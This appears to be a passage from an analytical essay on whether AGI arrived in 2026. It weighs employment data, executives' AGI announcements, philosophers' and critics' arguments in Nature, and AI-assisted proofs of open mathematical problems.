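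Narayanan compares AI with electricity. After scientists discovered the principles of electromagnetism, engineers had to turn them into useful products, and customers had to adopt those products. Factory owners who just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they rearranged their factories around small motors, which took decades. Similarly, an AI model can pass a test in a lab long before a law firm has reorganised its work, retrained its staff and found an insurer.

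He expects future jobs to be radically different from present ones. He also says the comparison with earlier technologies holds only until some discontinuity, which might come from AI that improves itself, but he doesn't expect even that to end work suddenly.

The comparison with electricity may still make AI adoption look slower than it will be. Factories built for steam had to be rebuilt to suit electric motors, but a firm could try an AI remote employee for a month without rebuilding anything, because the AI would fit into an office built for people. Concerns about legal responsibility and trust would still slow adoption, but at least some of the causes of electricity's delay would be absent.

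The sudden job losses in Imas and colleagues' model do not necessarily contradict Narayanan, because the model does not specify how long they would take. It compares the economy just below a threshold with the economy just above it, after every firm has adjusted, and that adjustment could take a month or thirty years. A small improvement in AI could therefore eventually make a huge difference to employment without producing any milestone that people would notice at the time. Narayanan would be wrong only if AI-only firms could start up and win customers very quickly.

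### The employment record

When announcing the paper, Imas wrote that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment. So far, the best-known evidence from the United States suggests the opposite order.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers. They found no widespread job losses from AI. But between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Since

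$$\frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.81$$

employment of young people in exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Base pay, which excludes bonuses, had adjusted much less than employment had.

Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing existing staff, and experienced workers show no comparable losses. The losses are largest where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks. The losses also fall on young people in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while employment has risen among experienced workers in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. We would expect this pattern if AI could replace book learning but not experience.

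Critics have offered other explanations for the gap. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, and others blamed overhiring by technology firms or remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remains after excluding technology firms and adjusting for interest rates and remote work. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain.

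But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before people used AI widely, and that the gap is larger in their data than in national surveys. In their full paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they call the results "early, descriptive indicators" and not estimates of what AI has caused, which seems the right level of confidence.

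*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when counting those who wanted a job but weren't looking. This could be true even if employment fell in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who can't get work as a programmer and becomes a teacher lowers employment in an exposed occupation without being unemployed.

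In Canada, a study by the national statistics agency found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, as reported in CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak job market would explain this better than AI would. AI could still be responsible for more of the change in the United States, where young people's employment grew in the less exposed occupations.

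Call centres are a good place to look for replacement because chatbots can plausibly answer customers' questions. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide at 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The number had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, but in no earlier quarter since 2009. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow along with other office work, but after ChatGPT's launch it stalled or fell while other office work kept growing.

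In the Philippines, a centre of the industry, employment has kept rising. Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports a trade association's count of 1.68 million full-time workers, up about 4%. The association also counts other outsourced office workers, so its figure isn't directly comparable with Revelio Labs'. In Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, even says that AI is "fueling" the industry's expansion. Companies may be automating some calls while moving others from expensive countries to cheap ones, which would fit Revelio Labs' finding that the decline began in rich countries.

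Employers' explanations for job cuts are another kind of evidence. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) notes that American employers cited AI in about 55,000 of the more than one million job cuts they announced in 2025, or roughly 5%. In the first nine months of 2026, they cited it in about a fifth, more than any other reason. In February, Jack Dorsey's payments company cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and he said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. These statements deserve some suspicion, because crediting AI sounds better to investors than admitting the company hired too many people.

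### Why employment can't settle the question

Even if AI caused all of these job losses, they would not show that AGI exists. A chatbot that answers routine questions about bills can replace call centre workers even if it can do little else, just as automatic telephone exchanges replaced operators.

Jobs can also disappear without any machine being able to do them. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that competing firms automate more than is good even for their owners, because each firm keeps all the savings from replacing its workers but bears only part of the lost sales when those workers stop spending. If a laid-off programmer stops eating at restaurants, a waiter may lose his job even if no machine can do it. In Gans and Landry's model, too, AI can eliminate jobs that it never automates.

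Steady employment is just as inconclusive. Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026) reports that Canada's unemployment rate fell to 6.4% that month, which was two months after Huang said that AGI had arrived. This is little evidence that he was wrong. An AGI might be too expensive or too new to have replaced many people, or the people it competes with might have accepted lower wages.

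By Bayes' rule, one year's employment figures should change our minds only a little. Suppose the chance of a large fall in employment is 20% in the first year after AGI arrives and 10% in a year without AGI, when a recession or narrower machines might cause one. These numbers are invented, but they don't seem unreasonable. Someone who started with a 10% credence in AGI should raise it to about 18% after a large fall and lower it to about 9% after a year without one. Twenty years of steady employment would be stronger evidence against AGI, especially if the system were cheap and legal to use, although it wouldn't rule out AGI in an economy like the one Restrepo describes.

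Finding out who does the new jobs would be more informative. In the past, automation has destroyed old work and people have moved into new work, a shift that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect. This happened partly because machines that did the old work well could not learn the new work. If one AI system began taking new kinds of jobs as soon as firms created them, without engineers preparing it for each one, that would be strong evidence of general intelligence, even if total employment never fell.

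## September 2026: the claim that AGI had arrived

Neither of the executives who announced AGI in September 2026 offered evidence of that kind or named any other test. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the claim at a press briefing on 3 September, when the company released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang of Nvidia made it three days later.

### What Brockman and Huang said

Brockman left each reader to decide whether Astra was AGI. *Reaching AGI* (Reece, 2026) quotes him as adding, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's launch posts listed benchmark scores and didn't use the term "AGI".

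His other remarks were vaguer. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a news report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Before the launch, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a prediction about how people will use a word, and a poll could test it, but the poll would measure opinions of Astra rather than its abilities.

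Brockman came closest to offering a criterion when he discussed computer use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he saw it as a possible start of the AGI era. He explained to Stratechery that earlier models could use a program only if someone had written a special connection to it. A model that can work with a screen, keyboard and mouse can attempt almost anything people do on a computer. This ability may well be necessary for replacing an office worker, but it isn't necessary for intelligence, since people were intelligent before computers existed. It isn't sufficient for either, because a system can attempt a task and fail.

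On 6 September Huang wrote on X, "AGI has arrived", and added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February.

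Huang's financial interest affects how much we can learn from his statement, though it doesn't make the statement false. He had already said "We've achieved AGI" in March (Kahn, 2026), citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Because he made the claim both before and after Astra's release, we can learn very little about Astra from it.

### Astra and the older tests

On 10 September, the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra's known results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years. It warned that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

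Besides its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness, Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. None of these results amounts to passing a test for AGI. ARC Prize says its benchmark can't prove AGI, and Phan and colleagues say much the same about Humanity's Last Exam. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote after the launch that the evidence was not yet sufficient.

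The AGI Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for two older tests, Turing's game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine has to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. But Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist, told Johnson, who writes for UC San Diego, that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building language models. If the designers can't explain even an ordinary email from the model, passing the test may show how little they understand the model more than how original it is.

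The AGI Society also notes that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its list includes Nilsson's employment test and a test from Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar home. Astra is software, so it would need a body to attempt the coffee test or the manual jobs on Nilsson's list. Because Astra hasn't taken these tests, they neither support Huang's claim nor count against Astra.

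The AI researcher Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test for it. He may be right that testing one skill isn't enough, but a varied enough set of tests could still provide strong evidence of AGI.

### The case that AGI was already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years before Astra. He told Musser that people now confuse generality with superhuman ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although barely articulate. In a 2023 essay, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford based their case on the models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Developers train a language model to predict the next word, but it can't do this well without learning a lot about the world, and people can then ask it to do almost anything.

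Agüera y Arcas treats breadth as sufficient for AGI, even at a low level of performance. In Google DeepMind's grid, such systems are general but only Emerging. Calling them AGI is consistent, but it makes AGI a much smaller achievement than most people expect. A 2023 chatbot would qualify even if no sensible employer would let it work alone, and AGI would have arrived about three years before the announcements of September 2026.

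In early 2026, Nature published a more demanding argument by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of their reasoning.

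They describe three tiers of evidence:

- The first is roughly Turing's, with basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The third is superhuman and requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They conclude that the best language models had already reached the first two tiers, and that the third can't be a requirement because so few people reach it. Chen told Johnson that many people expect AGI to know everything and solve every problem, but that "no individual human can do that".

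He is right that people often set the standard too high. Nobody could do every job on Nilsson's list, and few people could complete every game in ARC-AGI-3. If we call ordinary people generally intelligent, we can't refuse the label to a machine just because it is imperfect.

The positive part of the argument is harder to assess. Chen and his co-authors point out that we judge other people's intelligence from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. Bayes' rule gives the rate at which it does. If each pass is $r_i$ times as likely for an intelligent system as for an unintelligent one, given the earlier passes, then

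$$\frac{P(I \mid \text{all passes})}{P(\text{not } I \mid \text{all passes})} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times r_3 \times \dots$$

Suppose we start with a 10% probability that the system is intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9. Three passes with a ratio of 5 each multiply the odds by 125, which raises the probability to 93%. But if the trick that gets an unintelligent system through the first test usually gets it through the others, the second and third ratios might be 1.2, which would raise the probability to only 44%.

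The argument from breadth therefore depends on whether one unintelligent trick could explain all the successes. Leaked answers might explain an exam result, and a good persona might explain passing the Turing test, but neither would explain a working program for a new problem. Training on enormous amounts of similar material could explain more of the successes, which is why critics keep returning to it.

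Chen and his co-authors also say that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we have for language models. They are right, but we have a good reason for doing so. In a comment on Daily Nous, Tim Maudlin points out that knowing an answer came from an unaided human is itself relevant evidence. We can recognise fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but we should look more closely if we know that many people have been making imitation fruit. We start out knowing much more about people than about machines, so asking more of a machine isn't necessarily prejudice.

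Maudlin goes further and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can produce generally good answers without being larger than the universe, as Block's table would have to be. He assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question at issue.

### Learning slowly and waiting for orders

In their Nature comment, Chen and his co-authors answer several objections about missing abilities, with mixed success. One objection is that children learn concepts from a few examples while language models need vast amounts of data. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. But if both had to learn an unfamiliar game quickly, most of us would bet on the second. The example shows that skill doesn't depend on how fast someone acquired it, but not that intelligence is the same as skill, and under Chollet's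 definition the two are different.

Another objection is that language models don't set their own goals. The comment compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which we could call intelligent even if it only answered questions. Will Conner, also commenting on Daily Nous, responds that general intelligence might require forming new goals when circumstances change. The oracle does seem intelligent, so the comparison works if "intelligence" means a capacity to reason. It works less well if AGI means replacing human workers, since an employee who did nothing until asked a question would leave much of the work undone.

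The comment also argues that intelligence doesn't require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose mind was undiminished by his inability to move. Daniel Story replies that if human tasks define general intelligence, it is strange to call critics biased for including tasks that involve moving. The inconsistency is real, though the definition requires only "almost all" tasks, so a system that can't move could still qualify.

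*Turing cycles*, a blog post from February 2026, objects instead that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI", though the two phrases can mean different things. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by economic performance, which the comment doesn't try to establish.

### The replies in Nature

Nature published at least two replies. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus wrote one, and later posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. In the longer version, they say that general intelligence "would presumably entail strong benchmark performance", which would make benchmarks a necessary test, but that strong performance isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence.

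They give examples of success that doesn't come from the expected ability. In one medical study, models still answered accurately when key information was missing, which suggests they had found another way to the answer. In a comparison of judgements about news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as people. Comparing only the ratings would miss that when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models still gave confident ratings.

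These are good reasons not to infer human judgement from human-like answers, but weaker reasons to deny general intelligence, because plenty of intelligent people are overconfident. The economic evidence in the reply is weaker still. It includes a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but such forecasts depend on how firms use AI as well as on what it can do.

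Quattrociocchi and colleagues also think models lack persistent goals and the ability to reason over long periods and to work without people defining the task and correcting the results. They were writing before Astra. Brockman has since told Stratechery that many of the detailed instructions OpenAI had written to guide its models through its own work now made Astra perform worse, because it could find better ways by itself. Brockman is a company president praising a new product, but we would expect this sort of change if models were becoming less dependent on human help.

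In his reply, *AI and the human mind*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models aren't comparable black boxes, because intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, whereas we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. To establish AGI, he says, we would need behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

No behavioural test could be sufficient by that standard, and no computer program could meet it, because a program's mechanism always accounts for what it does. Like Stalker's reply to Moor, the standard assumes that explaining behaviour by a mechanism rules out explaining it by intelligence, and Vannacci gives no argument for that assumption. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of cells and chemistry, we wouldn't conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. It is also possible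 to know how developers train a model without knowing how it solves a particular problem.

### What the critics think Astra lacks

Marcus called Astra impressive on the day of its release and was pleased that it seemed to build symbolic models of the games in ARC-AGI-3, an approach he had advocated for years. But he said success on ARC-AGI-3 was not proof of AGI, and he expected "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". He was denying that the test is sufficient and predicting that Astra lacks an ability that general intelligence requires. Anyone can check that prediction by giving Astra open-ended real-world tasks.

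Marcus has been consistent about this. When Agüera y Arcas and Norvig announced AGI in 2023, he replied within about a week with *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). After Huang's post he complained of "no evidence and no definitions", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research firm Forrester. Forrester accuses him of helping to write one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. He made the bet ten months before the definition came out, so the dates don't fit that charge. But Forrester is right that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI.

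Joscha Bach's objection is about learning. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less than we have, and would learn and reason much better. He is claiming that Astra lacks an ability necessary for intelligence, but people would fail his test too, since it requires learning much better than they do. A fairer test would require a machine to learn from about as much experience as a person needs. Whether Astra fails that test depends on whether we count what it read in training.

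Ben Goertzel told Musser that he had been using Astra and that it did only what he could do himself, but faster. That isn't evidence against AGI, since a machine with exactly human abilities would also do only what a human could. He also complained that Astra lacks a creative spark. This is a claim that it lacks a human ability, but he would need to say how much creativity an ordinary person has and how we could recognise it in a machine.

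Continued learning is a more definite requirement. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, has co-founded a company to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he reasons that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it must be approximate and needs constant updating. Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he doesn't seem to have measured this, and he has a rival product to sell.

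Brockman told Stratechery that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He thinks it is a detail whether it does this by changing its internal numbers or by writing notes to itself, and he said that notes had worked surprisingly well. He is right if we care only about results. But notes seem better suited to facts than to skills. A new waiter can write down which table ordered the soup, but notes won't let him carry four plates as well as someone who has done it for a year. A fair test would check whether Astra gets better at an unfamiliar skill over months of practice, beyond learning more facts about it.

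In October, the philosophers Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith went much further, arguing in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, human intelligence comes from complex systems that no model can capture, and machines will never cope with open-ended environments in which the past is an unreliable guide to the future. They therefore claim that AGI requires an ability no machine can have. But people cope with such environments without an exact model of them, or of their own brains, so it isn't clear why a machine would need one.

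They also argue that rising benchmark scores are not good evidence, because answers leak, tests contain mistakes and developers train for the test. The history of SWE-bench Verified supports all three complaints, but none of them applies easily to a problem that nobody has solved.

### Proofs that nobody could have copied

AI systems solved several such problems in 2026. Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, according to Axios. Within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations that describe moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. No answer key existed for these problems, so leaked answers can't explain the results.

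Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down the models' earlier successes on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cited Terence Tao's view that the models had mostly searched through existing techniques and recombined them quickly, and noted that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Mathematicians had worked on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis for generations, so obscurity cannot explain why those problems had stayed open. The models may still have recombined existing techniques, as mathematicians do in most proofs.

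Solving an open problem isn't necessary for general intelligence, because nearly everyone would fail. It isn't sufficient either, because in 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program about as general as Deep Blue, settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. The recent proofs are more impressive partly because the systems behind them use ordinary language and can work on many other subjects. This makes it less likely that a narrow ability explains the proofs, but the evidence of breadth comes from the work on other subjects, not from the proofs.

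Mathematics also has an advantage that most work lacks, because a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a suitable form. Suppose a system finds a correct proof in only 1% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%$$

When a system produces many candidate proofs, a checker can pick out the correct one and discard the rest. A system that wrote 300 plans for saving a failing restaurant, three of them good, would be far less useful, because nobody could tell which three without trying them. Success at mathematics therefore doesn't show that a system is reliable where checking is slow or impossible.

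Still, a checker can only accept or reject the proofs it is given, and a system that guessed at random would never produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in any realistic number of attempts. Whatever produced the proof was very good at mathematics, even if it often failed.

An internal OpenAI model, which the company describes as more capable than Astra, found the Navier–Stokes proof, so it can't be credited to Astra. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with abilities shown by several, and Marcus and Brundage's bet similarly doesn't allow combining ten separate programs. The proof is strong evidence of the internal model's mathematical ability, but outsiders can't test that model on other tasks, such as following a film or calming an angry customer, so they can't find out how general it is.

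Astra's part was to convert the proof into a form that a computer could check and to verify it. That is close to the tenth task in Marcus and Brundage's bet, though the bet requires much more than one proof.
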